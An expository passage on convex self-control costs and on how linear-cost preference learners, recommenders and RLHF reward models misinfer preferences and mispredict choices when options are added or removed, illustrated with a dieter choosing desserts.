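Suppose a coin toss decides whether the small dessert is available. In the linear model, the dieter doesn't care whether the toss comes before or after the choice. With φ(d) = d², the dieter prefers to choose first. If the coin lands first, the menu is still worth 3.5 on average. If the dieter chooses first, turning down the half chance of a small dessert has a self-control cost of 0.25, rather than 0.5 as in the linear model, so the menu is worth 3.75.

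Independence fails outright in another comparison. The dieter prefers a menu with the small and large desserts (worth 1) to a menu with no dessert and the large one (worth 0). Suppose that after the dieter chooses, a coin toss cancels the order half the time, leaving the dieter with no dessert. The dieter still picks no dessert from the second menu, but the gap is now 1 rather than 2, so the cost falls from 4 to 1 and the menu is worth 3. The dieter picks the half chance of the small dessert from the first menu, which has a commitment utility of 3 and a cost of 0.25, so that menu is worth 2.75. Mixing both menus with the same third menu, which offers only no dessert, reverses their order, and Independence forbids this.

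Noor and Takeoka replace the Independence axiom with several weaker ones and keep the other axioms. Independence still holds for menus with a single option, where there is nothing to resist. Mixing each of two options with a third in the same proportion does not change which of them tempts the person away from the other. Replacing a temptation she resists with a weaker one cannot make her worse off.

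Another axiom, Weak Binary Independence, shows most clearly which part of full Independence the model drops. Suppose two menus of two options each are mixed in the same proportion with the same sure outcome, such as no dessert in the coin toss above. Replacing that outcome with a different one must not change which menu is better, but changing the proportion may. This fits the model because the size of the temptation gap depends on how much the options are diluted, not on what they are diluted with. The model drops full Independence's further requirement that the ranking stay the same at every proportion.

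These axioms allow the cost to depend on the gap but do not make it convex. To make it convex, Noor and Takeoka add two more axioms, Self-Control Concavity-1 and Self-Control Concavity-2. Both compare a menu where the person resists temptation with its sure equivalent, the single outcome she likes exactly as much as the menu.

The menu with none and large is worth 0, so its sure equivalent has a commitment utility of 0. Self-Control Concavity-1 requires the diluted menu to be at least as good as the diluted equivalent. Diluting each with an even chance of no dessert raises the equivalent to 2 and the menu to 3. The menu gains more because halving the gap removes three quarters of the self-control cost.

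Self-Control Concavity-2 applies the same idea to a mixture of two menus. Combining the menu of none and small (worth 3) with the menu of none and large (worth 0) gives the dieter a choice between no dessert and a coin toss between a small and a large one. The gap is 1.5 and the cost 2.25, so the combined menu is worth 1.75, compared with an average of 1.5 for the two original menus. The axiom requires the combined menu to be worth at least as much as that average. In terms of φ, the cost of an average gap must not exceed the average of the costs, so φ is convex. Noor and Takeoka prove that if the two values are always equal, the person's costs are linear and the model reduces to Gul and Pesendorfer's.

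### Where the person's behaviour reveals the cost

Noor and Takeoka's measure of the self-control cost, commitment utility minus menu value, works for any two-option menu where the person resists temptation. For the dieter, the menu of none and small gives a cost of 4 − 3 = 1 at a gap of 1, and none and large gives 4 − 0 = 4 at a gap of 2. Small and large gives 2 − 1 = 1, also at a gap of 1. The matching costs at a gap of 1 are a check on the model, which requires equal gaps to have the same self-control cost whichever options produce them.

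When the person gives in, the method gives only a lower bound on the cost of resisting. If the large dessert's temptation utility rises to 2.5, skipping it would cost 6.25 and leave −2.25, so the dieter eats it, and the menu of none and large is worth −1. This shows that resisting a gap of 2.5 costs at least 5, since the dieter would otherwise have skipped the dessert. But a cost of 5.5 or 50 would have led to the same behaviour.

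The axioms therefore determine φ only over gaps that the person sometimes resists. These gaps form an interval starting at zero, because diluting a temptation that she can resist produces a smaller one that she can also resist. Within the interval, her preferences determine the shape of φ once the units of u and v are fixed. Beyond it, φ need only be high enough that giving in is always at least as good as resisting, and Noor and Takeoka note that convexity has no behavioural meaning there. This is harmless as long as the possible options stay the same. If a new option had so much more at stake that she resisted a larger gap, we could infer little from her earlier choices about how hard she would find it.

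### Reasons to expect rising costs

The axioms describe a person with convex costs, but most of the evidence on whether people fit that description is indirect. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren (2019), in *Contract Design with Costly Convex Self-Control*, credit Fudenberg and Levine with introducing the idea of convex costs. Fudenberg and Levine's 2006 model treats a person as a patient long-run self and a succession of short-run selves who care only about the present. The long-run self can change what a short-run self wants, but doing so reduces utility for both. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the game between these selves can be reduced to one person maximising utility minus a self-control cost.

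Fudenberg and Levine's argument for convexity starts from an experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin, who asked people to remember a number of either two or seven digits and then choose between cake and fruit. With the real desserts in front of them, 63% of those remembering seven digits chose cake, compared with 41% of those remembering two. With photographs instead, the figures were 45% and 42%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fudenberg and Levine infer that mental work makes each unit of resistance harder. They argue that resisting should also make further resistance harder, since it uses the same mental resources. They also cite psychology experiments suggesting that self-control is a limited resource.

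This inference is plausible, but the cake experiment does not establish it. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that a linear cost with a slope that depends on memory load fits the data equally well. The two accounts make different predictions only when there is a third option. Fudenberg and Levine borrow an example from Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini in which a person chooses broccoli over frozen yogurt but switches to the yogurt when ice cream is also available. Adding ice cream can change the choice if costs are convex, but not if they are linear, because the ice cream is then what Fudenberg and Levine call a sunk cost. The example is hypothetical, so it does not test the prediction.

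Fudenberg and Levine (2011), in *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, add the everyday observation that people often reward themselves with food when they are working hard, as if working and resisting food drew on the same supply of self-control. They also look for support in a version of the Allais paradox, in which many people prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000 but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair divides every probability in the first by four, so someone who maximises expected utility would choose the same way in both. If the safe money is a temptation, dividing the probabilities by four also divides the temptation gap by four. A convex cost falls by more than that, so the person may resist the safer option in the second pair but not in the first.

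Fudenberg and Levine could explain most of the data on this and two other puzzles about risk using similar parameter values for all three, though they note that each puzzle has competing explanations. *Timing and Self-Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) presents a later version of the model in which the cost also depends on how much self-control the person has used recently. The dieter's φ might then be steeper after a hard day.

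Takeoka began from a similar idea, that people may find a sure thing more tempting than a gamble, and applied it to an experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma. Offered $100 now or $110 in four weeks, 82% of people took the $100. When either reward would arrive with a probability of only 0.9, the share fell to 54%, and at a probability of 0.5 it fell to 39%. Halving the probability halves both what a person gains by waiting and the temptation gap. With linear costs, the gain and the cost both halve, so nobody should switch. With φ(d) = d², the cost falls to a quarter, so waiting becomes easier to choose. When both dates were 26 weeks further away, 37% chose the earlier payment when the money was certain and 33% when its probability was 0.5. This suggests that the large shift in the first set of choices is related to the temptation of immediate money.

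These results are stronger evidence against linear costs than for convex ones. Takeoka mentions a theory by Yoram Halevy that explains the same data by assuming that people's plans are inconsistent over time. Noor and Takeoka say that further experiments are needed before anyone can claim that convexity is the explanation. The experiments also offered only two options at a time, so participants could not choose a compromise.

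*Convex self-control cost and Calorie Information* describes an experiment that compared menus of snacks whose calorie counts differed by more than 40 with menus where the differences were 40 or less. People chose the lower-calorie snacks more often from the menus with small differences. If both the temptation of a snack and the harm in eating it grow in proportion to its calories, convex costs predict this effect and linear costs do not. But that proportionality is a strong assumption, since a snack with more calories is not always tastier.

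### Willpower with a fixed limit

If self-control is a limited resource, one could also suppose that resisting temptation costs nothing until the resource runs out. Masatlioglu and colleagues model self-control this way in *Willpower and compromise effect*, and use the model to study the contracts a monopolist would offer. A person with willpower stock w can choose only options whose temptation gap is at most w, and she picks the one with the highest commitment utility among them. This is a limiting case of convex costs, in which φ is zero for gaps up to w and infinite for larger gaps.

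In their example, a customer is collecting a rental car. Ahead of time, the customer ranks an economy car best, a mid-size one second and a luxury one worst. The cars' temptation utilities are 0, 2 and 4, in that order.

| Cars available | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, mid-size, luxury | Luxury | Mid-size | Economy |
| Economy, mid-size | Mid-size | Economy | Economy |

A customer with a willpower stock of 5 can resist anything and takes the economy car. A customer with a stock of 1 always takes the most tempting car available. Neither violates WARP, but a customer with a stock of 3 does. When the luxury car is available, choosing the economy car would take 4 units of willpower, so this customer settles for the mid-size one. Without the luxury car, choosing the economy car takes only 2 units, so the customer takes it.

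In the condition for a reversal, a and b are both 2 here, φ(2) is zero and φ(4) is infinite, so the window starts at zero and has no upper limit. The customer takes the mid-size car however much better the economy car is, because no benefit can make up for willpower the customer doesn't have. The dieter with φ(d) = d², by contrast, would have skipped dessert even with the large one available if skipping it had been better than the small dessert by more than 3.

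The models also differ on when a person would want a temptation removed. The customer with a stock of 5 resists the luxury car at no cost, so has no reason to want it removed. The customer with a stock of 3 would want it removed, but only because that changes which car the customer chooses. Under the quadratic cost, the dieter would want a temptation removed even if it doesn't affect the choice. When the only options are no dessert and a large one, the dieter skips dessert, but that menu is worth 0 to the dieter, while a menu without dessert is worth 4.

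The models also differ when the middle option is removed. With a stock of 3 and only the economy and luxury cars to choose from, the customer takes the luxury one. Anyone who compromises because of a willpower limit must do the same, because if the best option is out of reach when all three are available, it stays out of reach without the middle one. The dieter with the quadratic cost, however, chooses no dessert over the large one. A fixed limit on willpower can therefore explain why the dieter eats the small dessert from the full menu and skips it when the large one is absent, but not the dieter's choices from all four menus together.

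Masatlioglu and colleagues give another pattern that a fixed willpower limit rules out. They use φ(d) = d² and four options whose commitment utilities, from best to worst, are 5.5, 2.5, 1 and 0, and whose temptation utilities, in the same order, are 0, 1, 2 and 2.5. The person takes the best option when the only alternative is the third, and the second-best when the only alternative is the worst. From all four together she takes the third, so merging the two menus leaves her with something worse than she would have chosen from either. A fixed limit cannot produce this result, because under such a limit she always picks the best option she has enough willpower to choose. They also show that, for any given finite set of options, a model with convex costs can reproduce every choice that a fixed willpower limit would produce.

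## Errors in the values the learner infers

Suppose the dieter's self-control cost is φ(d) = d², and several learners receive records of the dieter's choices without knowing this. From the full menu, the dieter takes the small dessert. From a menu with only two options, the dieter skips dessert if possible and otherwise takes the small one. Each learner's inferences depend on which of these choices it sees and what it assumes. The results for the dieter below are calculated from the models, not experimental findings.

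### Learning from the full menu alone

The simplest learner gives each option a single utility and assumes that the dieter takes the option with the highest one. If its data include only evenings with all three options, it ranks the small dessert first. The dieter never takes either of the other two, so a learner that initially values them equally will leave them tied. It then treats skipping dessert, with a commitment utility of 4, as no better than eating the large dessert, with a commitment utility of −1. An assistant that used this ranking to order the dieter's meal in advance would order the small dessert, which has two units less commitment utility than skipping dessert, even though the dieter faces no temptation at the time of ordering.

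The learner also assumes that its ranking holds on menus it has never seen. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) gives the example of a person who, facing three options, picks the first 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Under the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the odds between two options are the same on every menu, so the person must choose the first option over the second by 8 to 1 when offered only those two. If each option on the menu can instead raise or lower the appeal of the others, the same figures are compatible with any odds between the two. The dieter's choices on full-menu evenings therefore contain no evidence about what happens without the large dessert. The single-utility learner falsely assumes that its ranking still holds there.

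A linear-cost learner can at least consider the possibility that the dieter would rather have skipped dessert. When the dieter takes the small dessert instead of none, this learner infers that the self-control cost saved was worth at least as much as the commitment utility given up:

κ × [v(small) − v(none)] ≥ u(none) − u(small).

The difference in temptation utility is 1 and the difference in commitment utility is 2. Refusing a small dessert when it is the only one has a self-control cost of 1, which suggests a κ of 1. With these values, the inequality would require 1 to be at least 2, which is false. The dieter still chooses sensibly, because skipping dessert on the full menu means resisting a second unit of temptation, which costs 3. A linear-cost learner assigns the same cost to each unit, so it must misestimate at least one term in the inequality. Which term it misestimates depends on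 the information it already has.

Suppose the learner is given u and v, perhaps from questionnaires, and has to infer κ. Linear costs lead to the small dessert on the full menu only if κ is between 2 and 3, so the learner estimates the cost of refusing a small dessert to be in that range, when the true cost is 1. If it uses the softmax rule and picks the κ that makes the observed choices most likely, its estimate is 2.5 for any value of the noise parameter α, because at that κ the small dessert's choice score exceeds the other two scores by the same amount.

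This learner correctly infers that the dieter would be better off without dessert, but it underestimates the dieter's self-control. Someone with a κ above 2 would eat the small dessert even if it were the only one. The learner also overestimates how unpleasant the evening is. The dieter's self-control cost of resisting the large dessert is 1, so the full menu is worth 1. The learner estimates that the cost is between 2 and 3 and that the menu is worth between −1 and 0.

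When a person's choice reverses, the learner always overestimates the cost of refusing the middle option. As before, a is the difference in temptation utility between the good and middle options. The person takes the good option when only those two are available, so the difference between the two options' commitment utilities exceeds φ(a). When the person takes the middle option from the larger menu, the learner infers that κa is at least that difference. So κa must exceed φ(a). This argument doesn't use the quadratic form of the cost.

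For larger gaps, the learner can overestimate or underestimate the cost of self-control. If skipping dessert were better than the small dessert by only 1.5, the learner would infer a κ between 1.5 and 3. It would then estimate the cost of resisting a gap of 2 as somewhere between 3 and 6, while the true cost is 4.

The recommender of Anwar and colleagues has more quantities to estimate. In their test on film ratings, they took u from the ratings, but the algorithm still had to estimate how tempting each film was and how much weight each user gave to u. The choice data constrain only the product of κ and the difference in temptation. A κ of 2 with a temptation difference of 1 would therefore fit the dieter's choice as well as a κ of 1 with a difference of 2. In the first case the learner attributes the choice to weak self-control, and in the second to an unusually tempting small dessert. Their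 measure of prediction error is zero whenever the chosen item has the highest score, so it gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

### When the learner already has a figure for self-control

Now suppose the learner knows v and has fixed κ at 1, but has to infer u. The designers might have good grounds for choosing 1, since they could have measured the dieter's cost on the menu of none and small with Noor and Takeoka's method, which gives a cost of 1 for a gap of 1. Because the learner takes v as known, fixing κ is an assumption about the person, not just a choice of units.

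With κ at 1, the learner infers that skipping dessert is better than the small dessert by at most 1, but the true difference is 2. It also infers that the small dessert is better than the large one by at least 1, which is correct, since the true difference is 3.

The upper limit of 1 still allows the small dessert to be better than none, and many learners would conclude that it probably is. Suppose the learner first treats every difference between −3 and 3 as equally likely, where a positive number means that skipping dessert is better. After one noiseless choice from the full menu, it rules out everything above 1. It then lowers the probability that skipping dessert is better from one half to one quarter, and gives the true difference of 2 a probability of zero. If the learner allows for noise, the true difference stays possible but becomes less likely with each additional full-menu evening.

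This mistake is harder to notice than the earlier one because the learner has a correct measurement of the dieter's self-control. The error is in applying a figure from small temptations to large ones. If the designers had measured the cost on the menu of none and large, they would have found a cost of 4 for a gap of 2, or 2 per unit. The learner would then have inferred a difference of at most 2, which just includes the true value. But with a κ of 2, the learner would overestimate the cost of refusing a small dessert by a factor of two.

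### Learning from pairs

This problem does not arise when a linear-cost learner is given only choices from menus of two options. If it is also given u and v, the choice of none over the small dessert requires κ to be below 2, and any such κ also fits the other two choices. Even the single-utility learner gets the correct order, with none first and the large dessert last.

Any κ below 2 fits the choices from pairs, but no κ gives the right cost for both gaps. A κ of 1 is correct for a gap of 1 but gives a cost of 2 for a gap of 2, half the true figure. A κ of 1.9 is nearly correct for the larger gap but almost doubles the cost of the smaller one. Even a κ of 0, which means the dieter feels no temptation, fits. A learner that sees only pairs would put κ below 2, while one that sees only the full menu would put it at 2 or more for the same dieter, and nothing in either learner's data would reveal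 the error.

A linear-cost learner can fit the pairwise choices only because the large dessert isn't too tempting. If its temptation utility were 2.5 instead of 2, the dieter would choose no dessert over the small one, the small one over the large one, and the large one over none. No single ranking allows this cycle. The first choice requires κ to be below 2 and the last requires it to be above 2, so a linear-cost learner could not fit all three choices, even though each menu has only two options.

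Noise in the choices can also reveal that a learner's model is wrong. Suppose the dieter's choices follow the softmax rule with α = 1, applied to commitment utility minus self-control cost. The dieter then picks none over small 73% of the time, small over large 88% of the time, and none over large 73% of the time. A learner that gives each option a fixed score would use the first two figures to predict 95% for the third. The discrepancy is large, but a learner can find it only if it has repeated choices from all three pairs and checks their frequencies, not just which option the dieter usually picks.

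Experiments on food and temptation often produce data of this kind. Huseynov, Palma and Ahmad (2021), in *Does the magnitude of relative calorie distance affect food consumption?*, gave laboratory participants 40 menus of two snacks each. Both snacks on a menu were of the same type, brand and serving size, and participants had to eat their choice from one randomly selected menu. A second experiment, in a chain restaurant, used 86 menus of two meals. Calorie information made people 3 to 10 percentage points more likely to choose the lower-calorie option, but a larger calorie difference between the options reduced this effect by about 3 points.

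Huseynov and colleagues explain the offset by a self-control cost that depends on the menu. They used two-snack menus to isolate the effect of calorie distance and note that larger menus would need a more complex model. A learner that fits a separate score to each snack could account for much of this pattern by scoring high-calorie snacks higher. It would then infer that people like calories, without accounting for the difficulty of resisting them.

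More pairs might not settle the matter. Seshadri and colleagues propose a model in which every option can raise or lower the utility of every other option, and prove that no dataset whose menus are all the same size can determine its parameters. A designer who switches to a more flexible model may therefore still be unable to interpret the fitted values, although they could find conflicts within pairs like the ones above.

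### Pooling evenings with different menus

Most real records include choices from more than one menu. For example, a learner that uses the logit model with α = 1 and one free score per option might receive a record of a dieter's evenings. On a share p of the evenings, the only options are no dessert and the small dessert, and the dieter always skips dessert. On the rest, all three options are available, and the dieter always eats the small dessert.

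The dieter never takes the large dessert, so the learner can always improve its fit by lowering that option's score further. In the limit the large dessert has no effect on the predictions, and every evening becomes a choice between none and small. Let q be the probability that the fitted model gives to none. IIA forces q to be the same on both menus. The average log-likelihood per evening is

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

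Setting its derivative to zero gives p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), so q = p. The logit model makes q equal to 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the score of none minus the score of small. Solving for the gap gives

score(none) − score(small) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

The formula contains no commitment utility, temptation utility or self-control cost, so as long as the dieter's choices reverse in this way, the fitted preference depends only on how often each menu appeared. The table gives the result for three values of p. The last column repeats the calculation for a dieter with the same utilities who chooses by the softmax rule with α = 1, and so sometimes goes against the usual pattern.

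| Share of evenings without the large dessert (p) | Fitted gap, consistent dieter | Fitted gap, noisy dieter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.2 | −0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.79 |

At p = 0.1, the learner infers that the dieter likes small desserts much more than no dessert. At p = 0.9 it infers the opposite, and at p = 0.5 it infers that the consistent dieter is indifferent. Noise makes the gaps smaller, because the noisy dieter sometimes eats the small dessert when it is the only one and sometimes skips dessert when the large one is there. The sign of the gap still depends on p and changes at about p = 0.48. The designers of an online platform set p when they decide how often to show highly tempting items.

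More data doesn't correct the error. With 1,000 evenings and p = 0.1, the standard error is about 0.1 by the usual formula, so the learner's 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from roughly −2.4 to −2.0. As Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) discuss in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, estimates from a wrong model converge to what econometricians call pseudo-true values, which give the best fit the wrong model can achieve. In their logit example, no parameter values match all the observed choice probabilities, so the analyst must choose which to match most closely, and one option is to give the common cases more weight. Maximum likelihood does much the same with the dieter's menus. Andrews and colleagues find that a Bayesian would treat the pseudo-true value as the truth only under special prior beliefs, in which the model's errors are negligible, and that small changes to those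 beliefs can undo the result.

Similar reversals occur when language models learn from human preferences. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which 60% of people like one kind of message and 40% like another. When people choose between one message of each kind, the algorithm correctly gives the first kind a higher reward. When they choose among two messages of the first kind and one of the second, the 60% split evenly between the two they like. Each of those messages gets 30% of choices and the other gets 40%, so the algorithm gives the second kind a reward that is higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29.

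Another test used answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a question about the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. A prompted GPT-4 stood in for the human judges and chose GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs identified the preferred answer in around 70% of test cases, but accuracy fell below 50% when each training menu had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar reversal in simulated data, where the trained policy almost never produced a particular option when there was one alternative but almost always did when there were two.

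Each person in Xu and colleagues' thought experiment has a fixed ranking, unlike the dieter. IIA fails only for the group, because people differ and some messages are near-duplicates. The results are not evidence about self-control, but they show that a learner with one score per option can reverse a preference because of the menus in its training data. This can happen in a trained reward model as well as in a formula.

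The dieter calculation assumes that the same person, with the same tastes, faces both menus. In data from many people, the menu often depends on who is choosing. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, describes a delivery platform where half the customers prefer a sushi restaurant and half prefer a pizzeria. The platform adds an expensive second sushi restaurant, which nobody orders from, mainly to the feeds of sushi lovers. The first sushi restaurant then gets 10% of orders on feeds without the second and 90% on feeds with it, although no customer's choice has changed. Wang proves that people with fixed rankings can produce any pattern of choices when menus depend on their tastes.

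A learner with pooled data could thus make the opposite error and find menu effects where there are none. Seshadri and colleagues firmly rejected IIA in two surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) found evidence in the same two datasets that people's preferences were related to the means of transport available to them, so at least part of the apparent menu effect may come from differences between people. Even for a single dieter, the share p might be related to taste, for instance if the dieter goes to restaurants with large desserts on evenings when the craving is already strong.

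### Middle choices that no linear weighting can explain

The linear-cost learners so far could always find some values that fit the full menu. This is no longer true if the small dessert's commitment utility falls from 2 to 1.4 and everything else stays the same. On the full menu, after self-control costs, skipping dessert is still worth 0 and the large dessert −1, while the small dessert is now worth 1.4 − 1 = 0.4, so the dieter still eats it.

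A linear-cost learner that knows u and v cannot explain this choice, because 1.4 is below 1.5, the midpoint that the small dessert has to exceed. κ would have to be above 2.6 for the small dessert to beat no dessert, and below 2.4 for it to beat the large one.

A plot with temptation utility on the horizontal axis and commitment utility on the vertical axis shows why. None is at (0, 4) and the large dessert is at (2, −1). The small dessert, at (1, 1.4), is just below the straight line between them, which passes through (1, 1.5). Under the learner's assumption of linear costs, options with the same choice score u + κv lie on a straight line with slope −κ, and higher lines have higher scores. Whatever the slope, at least one of the other two options is on a higher line than the small dessert, so the learner never scores the small dessert highest. With convex costs, options that are equally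 good for the dieter lie on a curve. The curve through the small dessert bends down between the other two options and passes above both, so the small dessert is the best of the three.

This problem is well known in multi-objective optimisation, the search for good compromises between conflicting goals. *ParetoChat* (2026) defines a supported option as one that some weighted sum of the goals would select. An option is unsupported if no weighted sum would select it, even though no other option matches it on every goal and beats it on at least one. The small dessert is unsupported if we treat commitment and temptation utility as the two goals.

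*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) compares several ways of combining goals into a single number. When the curve of possible compromises between two goals bends toward worse outcomes, a weighted sum selects only the two endpoints, whatever the weights, while other formulas can select the options between them. Engineers who use a weighted sum will then miss designs they might have wanted, and a preference learner that uses one will fail to account for compromises people have already chosen.

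Unsupported options are not rare. *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) notes that in combinatorial problems, where each solution is made up of many separate decisions, their number may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. But how often people choose them depends on how strongly their self-control costs curve. The dieter takes the small dessert from the full menu whenever its commitment utility is above 1, and the choice reverses when the large dessert is removed as long as that utility is below 3. Linear costs can explain the full-menu choice only when the utility is above 1.5, so they fail in the lowest quarter of the range from 1 to 3.

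If the learner can revise the small dessert's commitment utility, it has to raise it from 1.4 to at least 1.5. The error can be this small only if κ is exactly 2.5. With κ fixed at 1, the learner has to raise the utility to at least 3, more than double the true value.

If the learner cannot revise u or v, it can only attribute the choice to noise. Under the softmax rule, its best option is again to set κ to 2.5, which puts the small dessert's score 0.1 below the other two. The probability it gives to the small dessert is then 1/(1 + 2 exp(0.1α)), which is highest when α is zero. So if the learner can also fit α, it sets α to zero and predicts that the dieter will take each option a third of the time. Even if the dieter ate the small dessert on a hundred evenings in a row, the learner would still model the choices as completely random. If the small dessert's commitment utility were 0.2 higher,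 at 1.6, its score could be 0.1 above the others, and the learner would make α as large as possible and model the same choices as perfectly consistent.

### What determines the direction and size of the error

The learner that knew u overstated the cost of refusing a small dessert by at least 1, and the learner that knew κ understated the advantage of skipping dessert by at least 1. Both errors come from the same shortfall in the linear inequality, u(none) − u(small) − φ(1), which is 2 − 1 = 1. The first learner adds this amount to the cost, and the second subtracts it from the difference in commitment utility. The actual errors may be larger because a full-menu choice gives only a bound on the inferred value.

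The shortfall cannot exceed the width of the reversal window, which depends on the curvature of φ and the spacing of the temptations. One measure of curvature is dφ″(d)/φ′(d), the percentage by which the cost of the next unit of resistance rises when the gap grows by 1%. This measure is 0 for linear costs and 1 for φ(d) = d², and Noor and Takeoka show that it does not depend on the units of u and v. With the dieter's temptation utilities, the largest possible shortfall is 0 for linear costs, about 0.8 for φ(d) = d^1.5, 2 for d² and 6 for d³.

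In the extreme case of a fixed willpower limit, the learner's error has no maximum. Suppose the rental-car customer of Masatlioglu and colleagues has a willpower stock of 3. A learner given this customer's commitment utilities would infer from the full menu that the self-control cost of refusing the mid-size car is at least the economy car's full advantage over it, when the true cost is zero.

Spacing matters because the middle option must differ in temptation from the options on either side. With quadratic costs and temptation utilities of 0 for no dessert and 2 for the large dessert, the window is 2 wide when the small dessert's temptation utility is 1, but only about 0.9 wide when it is 0.25. A middle option that is barely more tempting than no dessert can therefore cause only a small shortfall.

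The learner accounts for the shortfall by changing whichever quantities it doesn't hold fixed. In practice it may be unsure of all of them, and then how much it changes each depends on how confident it is in that quantity. Suppose it starts with the correct figures, a κ of 1 for small temptations and an advantage of 2 in commitment utility for skipping dessert, and sees the dieter eat the small dessert from the full menu. If it minimizes the sum of the squared changes to the two figures, it moves both to 1.5. If it gives changes to commitment utility ten times as much weight, it moves both to about 1.9, so nearly all of the error is in its estimate of the dieter's self-control.

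## Errors in predicting what happens when options are added or removed

People who run canteens or design recommenders have to predict what customers will choose from new menus. A linear-cost learner gives each option a fixed score, so it predicts that adding or removing an option the person doesn't choose won't change her choice. But for the dieter whose self-control cost is φ(d) = d², adding such an option can change her choice, and so can removing one.

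### Three changes to the dessert menu

In this example, two linear-cost learners are given the dieter's commitment and temptation utilities and have to estimate only κ. The full-menu learner has data only from evenings with all three options. Any κ between 2 and 3 fits every choice in that data, and the learner uses 2.2. The pairs learner has data only from menus of two options. Any κ below 2 fits every choice in that data, and the learner uses 1, the dieter's true cost for a gap of 1.

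The table shows how three changes to the menu affect the dieter's choice and the menu value. The learners' columns give their predictions for the menus before and after each change.

| Change | What the dieter does | Full-menu learner (κ = 2.2) | Pairs learner (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove large from all three | Small → none; value 1 → 3 | Small → small; value −0.2 → 2 | None → none; value 2 → 3 |
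| Add large to none and small | None → small; value 3 → 1 | Small → small; value 2 → −0.2 | None → none; value 3 → 2 |
| Remove small from all three | Small → none; value 1 → 0 | Small → none; value −0.2 → −0.4 | None → none; value 2 → 2 |

When the large dessert is removed from the full menu, the full-menu learner predicts that the dieter will still eat the small one. The dieter actually skips dessert, which is two units better in commitment utility. The learner gets the change in menu value almost right, predicting a gain of 2.2 when the true gain is 2, but it attributes the gain to the dieter no longer having to resist temptation, when all of it comes from eating better. The close match is also partly luck, since a κ of 2.9 would fit the same data and predict a gain of 2.9. A canteen manager who cared only about what people eat would wrongly conclude from the learner's prediction that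 removing the large dessert was pointless.

When the large dessert is added to the menu, the pairs learner wrongly predicts that the dieter will resist and that the menu's value will fall by one unit. Instead, the dieter switches to the small dessert, and the value falls by two units.

This error grows if the new dessert is more tempting. Suppose its commitment utility stays at −1 but its temptation utility varies. The pairs learner predicts that the dieter will have no dessert unless that temptation utility exceeds 5, but the dieter gives in and eats the large dessert once it exceeds about 2.7. Between those two values, the learner overestimates the commitment utility of the dieter's choice by five units. The full-menu learner's prediction is too pessimistic, though over a narrower range. It predicts that the dieter will give in once the temptation utility exceeds about 2.4, when the dieter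 would still settle for the small dessert.

When the small dessert is removed, the dieter chooses no dessert over the large one. The full-menu learner predicts this correctly with a κ of 2.2, but with any κ above 2.5 it would predict that the dieter eats the large dessert. Choices from the full menu place κ between 2 and 3 but don't show which side of 2.5 it is on. At the softmax estimate of 2.5, none and large have equal scores, so the learner gives each a probability of one half. A manager who relied on a κ of 2.7 would keep the small dessert to stop the dieter from eating the large one, although the dieter would eat no dessert if the small one were removed.

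### Whether the cost of resisting counts

Removing the small dessert raises the commitment utility of what the dieter consumes from 2 to 4, but lowers the menu value from 1 to 0. The dieter is better off under a consumption standard of welfare, which counts only the commitment utility of the option taken. The dieter is worse off under a net standard, which also subtracts the self-control cost of taking that option and so equals the menu value.

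Anwar and colleagues use a consumption standard, the enrichment of what users consume. They define enrichment broadly as whatever users genuinely wish to optimise, which could be their stated preferences or their long-term benefit. One argument for this standard is that the effects of a meal or an evening's study can long outlast the effort of choosing it. The standard is also easier to apply, because a platform can record what people consume but cannot record how hard they found it to choose, and a learner that assumes the wrong cost function will estimate that effort badly.

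Commitment utility represents how the dieter ranks single-option menus ahead of time, and menu value represents how the same person ranks all menus at that same time. By the menu ranking, the dieter prefers an evening with all three desserts to one with only none and large. The argument for the net standard is that anyone who accepts the dieter's ranking of single desserts but rejects the ranking of whole menus needs a reason for the difference. One possible reason is that people may be worse at predicting how hard it will be to resist than at judging what is good for them. But that is a claim about their forecasts, and it does not show that the effort is unimportant.

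Noor and Takeoka take the same view of effort in their axiom about replacing a resisted temptation with a weaker one. They point out that the person is no worse off even if she gives in to the weaker temptation, since the loss from giving in may be smaller than the cost of resisting. Suppose a fruit tart, with a commitment utility of 2.5 and a temptation utility of 1.5, replaces large in the menu of none and large. Resisting the tart would have a self-control cost of 2.25 and leave 1.75, so the dieter eats it. The menu value rises from 0 to 2.5, while the commitment utility of what the dieter consumes falls from 4 to 2.5. It seems hard to call this change bad for the dieter, since the dieter would ask for it in the morning.

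Anwar and colleagues suggest that platforms could let users choose at the outset between the paper's recommender and one that maximises engagement. They expect users always to pick the paper's recommender, because it serves the goals of the self making the choice. This would follow if that self cared only about what it will consume. But a user who ranks menus as the dieter does also cares about what she will have to resist, and might turn down a recommender that made her evenings healthier but much harder.

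The two standards can disagree under linear costs as well. In the full-menu learner's estimates, removing the small dessert improves consumption from 2 to 4 but lowers the menu value slightly, from −0.2 to −0.4. Removing any option other than the most tempting one never raises the menu value, whatever the shape of φ, because the self-control costs of the remaining options stay the same and the person has fewer options to choose from. The standards agree about removing the large dessert, which both improves what the dieter eats and raises the menu value. The net standard is the better choice if the aim is to respect the person's judgement ahead of time, but using it well requires a good estimate of φ.

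### Why a slate is not equivalent to its best item

Convex costs also undermine a theorem about recommenders by Anwar and colleagues, even when recommendations are judged as they judge them, by what the user consumes. They prove that if a platform knows everything about a user except her current outside option, it can do no better than to recommend one item at a time, choosing the available item with the highest expected enrichment for that round.

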